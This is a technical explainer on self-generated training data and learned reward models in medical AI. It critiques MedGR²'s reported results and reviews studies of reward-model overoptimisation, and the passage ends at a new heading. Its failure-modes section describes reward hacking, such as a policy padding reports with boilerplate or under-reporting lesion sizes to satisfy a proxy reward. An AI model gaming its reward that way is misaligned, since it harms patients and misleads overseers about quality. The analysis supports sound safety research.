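# Self-generated training data and learned reward models in a closed loop: can models improve past data scarcity without drifting?

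## How a system can write its own training data and grade it

Closed-loop training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system's own outputs, scored by its own reward signal, become its next training data. Most of the systems are large language models, or vision-language models that take an image together with text. One part, the generator, writes new questions, cases or worked answers. Another part, the reward model, has learned to give each of them a score that stands in for an expert's judgement. The policy, which is the model that will eventually answer real questions, trains on whatever scores well. The improved policy then helps to update the generator and the reward model, and the cycle starts again. (Some papers call the generator a proposer or challenger, and the policy a solver.)

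Researchers hope that such loops can make data for fields where expert labels are few, especially medicine. The risk is that nothing in the loop requires the data to be true. If the reward model misses some kind of error, the policy trains on answers that contain it, and the next reward model learns from that policy's answers. Evaluating any such system therefore means asking whether the reward stays reliable as the model changes, whether the data drift away from reality, and whether the gains hold outside the training task.

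### Why medicine runs short of labels

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, attribute the shortage to rare cases, the cost of physicians' annotation, and privacy law. The Pan American Health Organization's summary *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes* reports that over 300 million people have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases. That is an average of roughly 40,000 people per disease worldwide, and many diseases must fall well below it. Datasets for recognising childhood rare diseases from photographs of the face often hold only a few samples per condition, according to *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026). Pooling them across hospitals would help, but children's faces are among the most identifiable medical data, and HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in Europe and China's data laws all restrict sharing between institutions.

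Labelling also takes specialists' time. For *On the construction of a large-scale database*, a project on lung scans of patients with suspected clots, annotators spent about 82.5 hours on 1,500 studies, or about 3.3 minutes each. The project started with eight nuclear-medicine fellows but excluded five for unsatisfactory annotations or clashing schedules. Harder tasks take far longer. Outlining a pancreatic tumour by hand can take more than an hour per case, as *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports. These figures are scattered examples because few studies measure how long annotation takes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* calls expert time the most binding constraint in practice and says researchers rarely design around it.

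Letting a model do the labelling is tempting because it saves manual work. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports would take 63 to 126 hours by hand, or about $76 of language-model use. Labels that come from a model instead of a person or a program are called pseudo-labels.

Both of the usual ways to train a model after its initial pretraining run into the shortage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers. For a question x and an example answer made of tokens (word pieces) y₁, y₂ and so on, it minimises

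L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. Somebody has to have written that answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to make its higher-scoring answers more likely. The model writes the answers itself, so it needs no example answers, but every attempt needs a score. A short program can score answers in arithmetic or programming. A physician usually scores a diagnosis and its reasoning. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) calls expert evaluation the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. *MedGR²* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2025) describes this as a paradox, because RL needs good supervision to generalise better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and good supervision costs too much to scale.

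### The loop in five steps

The way out that Zhi and colleagues propose, for questions about medical images, has the same skeleton as most of the systems that followed.

1. The generator writes a batch of candidate examples, say a clinical case with a question and a worked answer.
2. The reward model scores each candidate.
3. A filter keeps the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and throws the rest away.
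4. The policy trains on the survivors, first by SFT, which gives it the format and a stock of competent answers, and then by RL, in which it writes several answers of its own to each question and receives a score for each.
5. The improved policy's answers provide fresh material for retraining the reward model, and the best examples can retrain the generator. Then step 1 comes round again.

Real systems merge or skip steps. Some have no SFT stage, some freeze the reward model, and some replace the reward model with a judge, which is any model that grades answers, whether trained or only prompted to do so.

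The reward model is riskier to use in step 4 than in step 3, where it only selects among existing candidates. In step 4, training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the score, so it amounts to a search for high-scoring answers, including those the reward model scores too high.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An expert, or something standing in for one, sees two answers to the same question and picks the better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard recipe: take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and fit it so that chosen answers get higher numbers than rejected ones. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores s₁ and the rejected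 one s₂,

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

and the loss for that pair is −log P. With the chosen answer ahead by 2, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13. A tie gives 50% and 0.69. With the chosen answer behind by 2, the probability is 12% and the loss 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A fixed threshold in step 3 therefore isn't guaranteed to mean the same thing after the reward model is retrained, unless someone recalibrates it. The loss also constrains scores only for the kinds of answers that appeared in the comparisons. As a result, the reward model, which Lambert calls a proxy objective, may rank new answers badly if it was trained on older ones.

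### Why a half-solved question teaches most

The RL method in most of these systems is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on each question. GRPO drops that network and compares the policy's answers with one another. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, each answer gets a reward, and the method computes an "advantage" for each:

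advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one less likely.

For example, eight answers to a question might each get a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets about +2.6 and the seven wrong ones about −0.4 each. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

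Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the exact size of the update. With k right answers out of G, the update is a direction (towards the right answers, away from the wrong ones) multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers, that factor is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one or seven are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong and so produce no update.

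The same shape appears if we start from p, the policy's chance of getting the question right. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p). This is also the chance that, of two answers drawn in turn, the first is right and the second wrong, so it measures how often a useful comparison turns up. Since p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², it reaches its maximum of ¼ only at p = ½. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distance between the starting policy and the best policy for a question is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β sets the strength of a penalty for straying from the starting policy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which flattens the curve. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update follows the square root of p(1 − p) instead, which still peaks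 at p = ½.

The effect also shows up in practice. Bae and colleagues trained models only on maths questions of middling difficulty, re-measuring difficulty as training went on. Averaged over five tests, this beat plain GRPO by 4.2 points with a small model and 4.5 with a larger one, in fewer than half the training steps.

So a generator that writes its own questions has good reason to aim for ones the policy gets right about half the time. In those maths experiments, though, a program could determine the right answer. In a closed loop, p is the share of answers that the loop's own grader accepts. The grader can accept some answers and reject others because the question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong, and the loop may have no way to distinguish such a question from a hard one.

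A learned reward also usually produces an update when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, whereas a binary correctness reward produces none. Suppose eight answers are all correct and the reward model scores them between 0.80 and 0.82. GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation, which makes these small differences count as much as large ones. The policy is then pushed towards whatever the reward model scores higher among correct answers, which might be clearer reasoning or just length.

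### What a filter lets through

Filtering can raise the share of right answers in the data. Suppose 60% of generated answers are right, and the reward model accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 accepted answers are right. That is 82%, up from 60% before filtering.

Now suppose the policy learns to make errors that the reward model accepts, so that 60% of the wrong answers pass instead of 30%. The filter then accepts 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to 54/78, or 69%. But the overall pass rate rises from 66% to 78%, which would look like an improvement to anyone watching only the loop's own numbers.

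Before filtering, the odds of a right answer are 1.5 to 1. The filter multiplies these odds by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones, which is 90/30 = 3 in the healthy case and 90/60 = 1.5 in the degraded one. If this ratio is 1, the filter doesn't improve the data, and below 1 it makes the data worse. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a looser version of this rule in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of medical AI agents, where they write that self-training works only if the quality filter's accuracy stays above some threshold.

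A second round may improve the data less than the first, because the policy has now trained on the errors that the reward model accepted. If the policy reproduced the accepted data perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, everything it wrote would pass and accuracy would stay at 82%, whereas multiplying the odds by 3 again would raise it to 93%. Further progress needs either a policy that generalises beyond its examples or a reward model that has learned something new since the last round. The second possibility is the only reason to retrain the reward model in step 5, though it is a separate question whether the reward model can learn anything new from inside the loop.

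### Three ways to fail

Reward drift is a widening gap between what the reward model scores highly and what is actually good. The drop from 82% to 69% is an example. Zhu and colleagues give two clinical examples. A template full of empty boilerplate can satisfy a reward for complete reports, and a model can raise a reward for consistent measurements by under-reporting the size of lesions, so that a patient's scans look stable over time. Overoptimisation, a related term, means pushing a learned reward up past the point where true quality stops rising. Detecting either problem requires an outside judgement of the policy's current answers.

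Distribution drift is a shift of the generated data away from real data, often by losing rare cases. It can happen even when every accepted example is correct. Suppose 5% of the correct examples concern rare conditions, and the reward model passes half of those but 90% of the others. After one round, the rare share is 2.8%. If the generator then matches the new proportions and the pass rates stay the same, the share falls to 1.6% after two rounds and 0.9% after three. Average accuracy barely changes, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because rare cases contribute little to the average. Repeated training on model output can end in model collapse, a loss of both variety and accuracy.

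Gains may also fail to transfer, even with a sound reward and realistic data. A loop that writes multiple-choice questions can make a policy better at choosing from a list, but real patients don't come with a list of possible answers. For this reason, Tian and colleagues insist that a model's validity on its training distribution does not guarantee its clinical performance. Only a test on different tasks, hospitals or patients can show whether the gains carry over.

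### Where outside information can enter

An anchor is information from outside the loop, such as real records, retrieved documents, a program's check, or a clinician's verdict. Almost every system has one, so the useful questions are where anchors enter the loop and how often the system uses them.

| Point in the loop | What can enter | What it can hold in place |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | Expert-labelled examples, human preference pairs | The starting point, with less effect as generated data pile up |
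| Generating | Retrieved documents, knowledge bases, real images | The content and spread of the cases |
| Scoring and filtering | A program's check, a known answer, a clinician's verdict | The accuracy of what gets through |
| Training | Real examples mixed in each round | The balance of common and rare cases |
| Updating the reward model | New expert comparisons of current answers | The reward, as the policy changes |
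| Testing | Patients, hospitals and tasks that training never touched | Nothing directly, but it shows when to stop |

Synthetic data can work well when it is anchored to existing knowledge. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that a model trained only on synthetic patient cases, written from structured knowledge bases, performed about as well as one trained only on real case reports. This is encouraging for fields with little data, but people compiled the knowledge bases, so the result doesn't show that a closed loop can work without a good deal of human knowledge.

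Zhu and colleagues list four kinds of check that clinical work already produces and that can be used at the scoring step. Some take milliseconds, such as checking whether a reported tumour diameter matches the outline on the scan. Rules can test whether a report fills its required fields or a follow-up interval falls within guidelines. Pathology or surgery can confirm an imaging diagnosis days or months later. Patients' outcomes come last, and they depend on many things besides the diagnosis. Only the quick checks are fast enough for a training loop to run thousands of times, but they are also the easiest for a model to pass while being wrong about the patient.

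*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) sorts self-training systems by whether they receive tasks with true labels, seed material without labels, or no external data. Even the last kind starts from a model pretrained on human text, so "zero data" means that the loop receives no external data after it starts.

An anchor doesn't have to be big, either. In the filtering example, a clinician who graded 125 randomly chosen answers would find about 50 wrong ones. With those 50, the pass rate for wrong answers can be estimated with a standard error of six or seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 30% from 60%.

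## MedGR²: a generator and a reward model for medical images

MedGR² trains a model to answer questions about medical images, from CT scans to photographs of the retina. Zhi and colleagues released a preprint in August 2025 and published the final version in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The system has every part of a closed loop, and they describe it as a "virtuous cycle" in which the generator and the reward model improve together without further human effort. Their 7-billion-parameter policy scores 87.45% on a large benchmark, almost 20 points above a model ten times its size. But the table behind that score contains inconsistent numbers, and none of the experiments shows how much the second and third iterations of the loop contributed.

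### One cycle

Each training example is a triple of an image, a question about it, and an answer with its reasoning. The generator is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial Google model, which writes the text for existing medical images. Zhi and colleagues tried three prompts. In one they asked directly for a question and an answer, and in another they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the third, a "meta-cognitive" prompt, they asked the model to first consider the type of question and the form its answer should take. They found that the meta-cognitive prompt gave the most varied and clinically sensible triples, and used it for the main runs.

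The reward model began as a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. An added layer outputs a score between −6 and 10, which is meant to reflect whether the answer fits the image, the reasoning is coherent, and the question matters clinically. The policy is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

Each cycle follows the five steps of the general loop, starting with about 50,000 new triples. Triples that pass the filter join the training set, and the policy trains on the whole set with SFT. In the GRPO stage, the reward combines the reward model's score with a check against the triple's answer. The reward model then retrains on preferences between the policy's new answers. Retraining the generator is optional.

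Zhi and colleagues ran three cycles, for a total of about 150,000 triples, but they don't report how many passed the filter or where they set the threshold.

The training set only grows. In the published algorithm, the reward model scores each triple once, when it is new. A wrong answer accepted in the first cycle therefore stays in the set, even if the retrained reward model would have rejected it. The starting examples also stay, but they make up a shrinking share of the data.

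Zhi and colleagues don't specify who or what decides which of two answers is better when the reward model is retrained. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranked the first batch of pairs. If it also ranks the later ones, each cycle adds judgments from outside the loop. If the current reward model ranks them, retraining mostly reinforces its existing rankings. If the winner is whichever answer agrees with Gemini's, the reward model learns to predict Gemini's answers. The claim that the reward model "co-evolves" with the policy means something different in each case.

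### What the reward model can learn from four grades of text

Instead of the usual comparisons, Zhi and colleagues describe a dataset with four grades, each with a fixed score. Original reports by radiologists get 10. Copies of these with some words swapped for synonyms get 6. Texts with phrases deleted at random, which leaves them incoherent, get 0. Irrelevant or hallucinated responses get −6. The reward model R learns to predict the score r of a text x by minimising the squared error

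L = (R(x) − r)²

averaged over the dataset. If the model can't distinguish two kinds of text, the prediction that minimises this loss is their average. A model that couldn't tell original reports from an equal number of synonym-swapped ones would give both an 8.

An answer might describe a collapsed right lung, in good radiological prose, when the X-ray shows a collapsed left lung. Because the answer is complete and on topic, it resembles the responses that score 10 and 6 far more than those that score 0. The −6 grade, which covers hallucinated findings, comes closest to covering this error. But Zhi and colleagues don't describe how they produced the −6 responses. If most of them concern the wrong organ or wander off the question, the reward model can achieve a low loss by checking fluency and topic, without comparing the side named in the answer with the image.

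To learn that comparison, the reward model would need equally well-written competing diagnoses of the same image, with reliable labels showing which is right. The loop is supposed to replace these expensive labels.

The artificial damage can also teach the reward model the wrong thing. Deleting "no" from "no fracture" reverses a finding, yet the result gets the same 0 as a garbled sentence. The synonyms come from WordNet, a general database of English words that lists "keen" as a synonym of "acute", so a report that changed "acute haemorrhage" to "keen haemorrhage" would still get a 6. Radiologists don't normally report on skin lesions, retinal photographs or microscope slides, all of which appear in the benchmark, so the top grade probably has few or no examples for those images.

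It is also unclear how much the four grades contributed. Zhi and colleagues mention only a seed set of 2,000 preference pairs from GPT-4o when they describe the actual runs. Such pairs have no fixed scores, so they would need some conversion to fit the squared-error loss, and Zhi and colleagues don't describe one.

Small vision-language models start out as poor judges of medical answers. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,026 questions about medical images, kept only hard ones, and paired each with two model-written answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer in each pair, and 32 models then judged the same pairs. Four open models with three to about four billion parameters agreed with the doctors 56% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which MedGR² uses as its policy, agreed 65% of the time. Some models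 built for medicine were near chance.

These figures are for models that had not been trained to judge medical answers. The judges that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned improved substantially, so a trained 3B reward model could do much better than 60%. It is unknown whether MedGR²'s did, because Zhi and colleagues never compared its scores with clinicians' judgments.

### How little a right answer may count

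During RL, the policy's answer a′ to a question about an image receives

reward = 0.8 × R(a′) + 0.2 × match

where match is 1 if the final answer agrees with the one in the triple and 0 otherwise. For the generated triples, Gemini wrote that answer, so it is a pseudo-label.

The reward model's score R runs from −6 to 10, while match runs from 0 to 1. If R enters the formula unscaled, a wrong answer with R = 8 gets 6.4, while a right answer with R = 7 gets 5.6 + 0.2 = 5.8. In that case, being right adds only as much to the total as raising R by a quarter of a point.

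Rescaling the score to between 0 and 1 first would reverse the order. The wrong answer would get 0.8 × 14/16 = 0.70 and the right one 0.8 × 13/16 + 0.2 = 0.85. To win, a wrong answer would need a reward model score more than four points higher than the right answer's before rescaling. Zhi and colleagues mention no rescaling.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't correct the imbalance, because it scales both parts of the total reward equally. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, and the reward model's scores vary with a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to correctness. Without rescaling, the score contributes 0.8² = 0.64 to the variance of the reward and correctness contributes 0.2² × ¼ = 0.01, or about 1.5% of the total. With rescaling, the score contributes only (0.8/16)² = 0.0025, so correctness accounts for 80%. The RL stage therefore trained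 the policy mainly to agree with the answer key if the scores were rescaled, which takes one line of code, and almost entirely to raise the reward model's score if they weren't.

### The reported gains

The main test is OmniMedVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) built it from 73 collections of medical images that already had labels, such as the name of a disease. They used templates to turn the labels into questions, and GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote the wrong options. The benchmark has 127,995 questions on 118,010 images. Each question has two to four options, and random guessing is right about 28% of the time.

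Zhi and colleagues also tested on the health and medicine part of MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images. They report these accuracies, in per cent, for the same 7B model after each stage of training:

| Training | OmniMedVQA | MMMU, health and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.63 | 69.42 |
| Ordinary SFT on reference answers | 81.32 | 73.18 |
| SFT on filtered generated data | 85.56 | 76.83 |
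| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 87.45 | 78.66 |

The gains on MMMU are the best evidence that the training helps outside the benchmark. Ding and colleagues count 1,752 questions in that part of MMMU, so if Zhi and colleagues used them all, each score has a standard error of about one point. In that case, the full system's 5.5-point lead over ordinary SFT is too large to be sampling noise, but the 1.8 points that GRPO added could be. MMMU is an exam and doesn't test performance on real patients.

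In another experiment, Zhi and colleagues isolated the filter's effect by comparing SFT of the policy on the highest-scoring generated examples with SFT on the same number chosen at random. The top-scoring examples gave clearly better results at every size from 1,000 to 8,000. Since both sets came from the same generator and were the same size, the difference comes from the reward model's choices. Training on the best 2,000 gave 84.6%, more than training on 11,000 unfiltered examples.

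So the reward model does pick useful training data, at least for this benchmark. It can do so despite its weakness on plausible errors, because a filter can help a lot by discarding incoherent or badly formatted examples, or questions that have little to do with the image. The reward model may also score some kinds of image higher than others, which a comparison of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal.

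In the same experiment, GRPO, the RL stage, helped most with 1,000 to 4,000 filtered examples, but at 8,000 the policy did slightly better without it. Zhi and colleagues suggest that imitation is sufficient when there are enough good examples, and they recommend RL where data are scarce. However, the full system generated 150,000 candidates. Unless the filter rejected about 95% of them, the system had more than 8,000 examples to train on, and their explanation doesn't account for the 1.9 points that GRPO added.

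### An overall score that doesn't match its parts

Zhi and colleagues also break down the OmniMedVQA results by image type. The next table gives their figures for the untrained 7B model, ordinary SFT with 3B and 7B models, and MedGR² before and after GRPO. The second-to-last row gives plain averages recalculated from the columns.

| Image type | Untrained 7B | SFT, 3B | SFT, 7B | MedGR², SFT only | MedGR² with GRPO |
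|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 60.44 | 66.00 | 97.75 | 99.86 | 99.58 |
| MRI | 58.44 | 60.81 | 60.15 | 64.57 | 65.00 |
| X-ray | 73.99 | 69.37 | 69.37 | 87.52 | 92.65 |
| Ultrasound | 50.46 | 45.11 | 45.11 | 47.14 | 46.47 |
| Dermoscopy (magnified skin) | 62.48 | 62.11 | 62.11 | 74.34 | 74.55 |
| Fundus (retinal photographs) | 67.66 | 63.95 | 63.95 | 73.07 | 95.55 |
| OCT (retinal cross-sections) | 67.40 | 65.66 | 65.66 | 95.62 | 94.42 |
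| Microscopy | 61.87 | 60.83 | 60.83 | 71.20 | 67.86 |
| Plain average | 62.8 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Overall, as printed | 60.29 | 61.73 | 81.32 | 85.59 | 87.45 |

The eight final scores average 79.5%, eight points below the printed 87.45%. Weighting each image type by its number of questions in the open-access part of the benchmark lowers the average to 75.6%. MRI supplies 36% of those questions, and the policy scores 65% on them. To reach 87.45% overall, it would need to average practically 100% on the other image types, where it now averages about 82%.

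A test set with far fewer MRI and ultrasound questions could produce the reported total, but Zhi and colleagues don't describe one. MRI makes up 42.8% of their training data.

The baseline has a worse problem. The 3B and 7B models trained by ordinary SFT have identical scores, to two decimal places, on six of the eight types. Two models of different sizes wouldn't match that closely by chance, so somebody probably copied one row into the other. The 7B row averages 65.6%, but its printed overall score is 81.32%. The untrained 7B model scores 60.29% in this table and 73.63% in the comparison of training stages. The preprint and the AAAI version have the same figures throughout.

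MedGR² still beats most of its rivals after recalculation, but by smaller margins. Its lead over the untrained 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL falls from 19.7 points to just under 10 on plain averages. Its lead over ordinary SFT can't be measured properly because only CT and MRI appear to have genuine 7B baseline scores. On those two, SFT on generated data beat ordinary SFT by 2.1 and 4.4 points.

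Scores also vary widely across image types. Ultrasound stays near 47% throughout training, below the untrained model's 50%, while HuatuoGPT-Vision, a 34-billion-parameter medical model, gets 82%. Microscopy rises to 71.2% with SFT, then falls to 67.9% after GRPO.

Almost all of GRPO's benefit comes from photographs of the retina, where the score rises from 73% to 96%. Across the other seven image types, gains and losses nearly cancel, with an average change of 0.04 points. A general improvement in medical reasoning should raise scores on more than one or two types. It seems more likely that the policy learned the answer format or a regularity in the retinal questions, though the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

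### Med-R1 and the value of real labels

The closest rival in the table is *Med-R1*, which has no generator and no learned reward. Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built it by training an older Qwen model with 2 billion parameters on OmniMedVQA's own questions, using GRPO. The model got one point for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, and one for choosing the right letter. This reward needs only an answer key, although Zhi and colleagues group Med-R1 with methods that need expert preference data.

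Zhi and colleagues list the 2B version of Med-R1 at 70.77%, far below MedGR². That number comes from a test of how well training on one type of image carries over to others. Lai and colleagues trained eight models, one per image type, and tested each on all eight types. The score for CT, for example, is an average over one model that trained on CT and seven that didn't. Zhi and colleagues compare these averages with the scores of a policy that, by their account, trained on all the types together.

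The table below separates the two cases, which gives a fairer picture. The middle column shows each Med-R1 model's accuracy on held-out questions of the type it trained on, and the last column shows the range for the seven models trained on other types.

| Image type | MedGR² with GRPO | Med-R1, trained on this type | Med-R1, trained on another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 99.6 | 98.3 | 54–80 |
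| X-ray | 92.7 | 95.9 | 71–81 |
| Fundus | 95.6 | 92.4 | 63–77 |
| OCT | 94.4 | 99.2 | 64–76 |
| MRI | 65.0 | 99.3 | 63–74 |
| Ultrasound | 46.5 | 99.9 | 49–53 |
| Dermoscopy | 74.6 | 95.1 | 64–75 |
| Microscopy | 67.9 | 93.5 | 66–72 |

On CT, X-ray and both kinds of retinal image, MedGR² performs like a model trained on real labels for that image type, but on MRI, ultrasound, dermoscopy and microscopy, it does no better than a 2B model trained on a different type. The test questions may differ between the two papers, so small gaps mean little, but these gaps are 20 to 50 points.

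Scarcity can't explain the weak results on half of the image types, because MRI is one of them and is the most common type in MedGR²'s training data. Perhaps Gemini writes poor questions about MRI and ultrasound, or the reward model lets through the wrong ones. Or the policy may have had access to real labels for the four strong types. Where real labels existed, a much smaller model trained with a right-or-wrong reward averaged 97%, against 79.5% for MedGR². That is hard to reconcile with Zhi and colleagues' claim that their generated data are better than human-curated data.

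Scores near 100% don't mean that Med-R1 has mastered radiology, though. Lai and colleagues split the questions 80–20 into training and test sets, and the questions come from templates applied to a few dozen image collections. A model can score well by learning what images from a particular collection look like and which answers go with them, a skill that would be of little use in a hospital.

The ultrasound baseline is also uncertain. Lai and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 30.66% on ultrasound, while Zhi and colleagues reported 50.46%. For the older Qwen2-VL-7B, they reported 36.01% and 51.11%, respectively. If the lower figures are right, MedGR² did improve on ultrasound, by about 16 points, but still scored far below a model trained with real labels.

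When Lai and colleagues told their Med-R1 model to give only a letter, with no reasoning, average accuracy rose from 69.9% to 72.5%. They suspect that a model without good medical examples falls back on general habits of reasoning that don't suit the images. This result bears on the design of the MedGR² reward, which puts 80% of its nominal weight on a score that partly reflects the quality of reasoning. OmniMedVQA grades only the final choice, so it can't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

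### Whether the cycle improved itself

Zhi and colleagues ran the loop three times, but both versions of the paper report only final results. Scores by cycle would show whether accuracy kept rising, say from 80% to 84% to 87%, which would support the idea of a self-improving system, or reached 87% after the first cycle and stayed there. Neither version includes a control run with a frozen reward model or compares an updated generator with a fixed one. The generator may never have changed, since the description of the runs mentions only calls to Gemini with the chosen prompt.

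Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of larger ones, may be a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-4o supplied the preferences that started the reward model. Both are strong commercial models, and distillation often works well without any loop. The experiment with 2,000 examples fits this explanation, since one small filtered batch gave 84.6% and the complete generated dataset gave only about one point more.

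Distillation could still be useful to a hospital that wants a small model to run on its own machines. But it transfers knowledge already in Gemini and GPT-4o. If both models lack knowledge of a rare disease, this design would not supply it, and the reward model has no training that would help it detect the gap.

It is also unclear where the training data came from. Zhi and colleagues write in one place that the SFT version trained purely on generated data, but in another they describe training on the full OmniMedVQA training set. According to the caption of their main table, each model trained on the part of that set for the relevant image type. They also refer to official training and test splits and to more than 300,000 examples. Hu and colleagues describe OmniMedVQA as 127,995 questions for testing models that haven't trained on them, and they describe no such splits. The algorithm can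 remove duplicates of earlier triples, but Zhi and colleagues mention no check that the generator's images are absent from the test set. If real labels or test images got into the training data, the result is much weaker evidence of what a loop can do when labels are scarce.

If the generator were fixed, the policy's own answers would never enter the SFT data, so the data couldn't drift by copying the policy's errors from one cycle to the next. The reward model would still change, though, and its selection could gradually favour common conditions or a certain style of answer. The paper reports neither the mix of accepted cases in each cycle nor any clinician's review of them.

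A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the effect of the loop from the effect of distilling Gemini. Gemini would write all 150,000 triples in one pass, the first reward model would score them, and a fresh copy of the policy would train on the triples that passed. If that policy matched the one trained over three cycles on the same test questions, retraining the reward model would have added nothing.

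## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly against a learned reward

MedGR² changed its data, policy and reward model together, so its results can't show the effect of repeated training against a learned reward alone. Other researchers have studied that effect separately by keeping the source of the questions fixed and scoring the policy after each round with a grader not used in training.

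### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward drift using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of paying for thousands of human judgments. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used its labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained a policy to raise a proxy's score. At any point, they could score the same answers with the gold model and compare.

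They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the answers that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under RL followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is back to zero when d is 12.2. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout.

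For the true reward to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. Random noise can't explain the fall. If a proxy's score is true quality plus noise, a very high score is probably partly luck, so the true reward rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a systematic error. If longer answers in the training data are usually better, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.

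Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, worked no better than stopping early. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. MedGR²'s seed set had 2,000 pairs. Its reward model started from a much newer pretrained model and so may need fewer, but 2,000 is still a small number for three cycles. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, which is the law a hospital with few labels would need most.

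### Retraining the reward model between rounds

One remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict that splitting a distance d into k equal rounds would raise the final reward by βd log k. In the example above, covering the distance of 12.2 in four rounds would give a true reward of 6.8 instead of zero. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

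Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model selected the better answer in each pair. They then trained a new proxy on these choices and trained the policy against it.

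The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from its original SFT version each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every variant. The average gap also understates the problem, because the proxy and gold score distributions diverged again at high KL divergence. Errors among the highest scores matter most, since RL pushes the policy towards them.

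Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only those from the latest round. Averaging the old and new proxies brought no clear benefit at the smaller size, but some ways of combining larger proxies came close to the best results.

Restarting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers, which leaves RL little variation to learn from. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. The drawback of restarting from the SFT model is that progress carries over only through the reward model.

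In every round, though, new labels came from the gold model, which defines what is good in this experiment. The results therefore show what retraining can achieve with a perfect grader outside the loop. They are relevant to MedGR² only if an outside judge kept ranking its new pairs.

### One model that answers and grades

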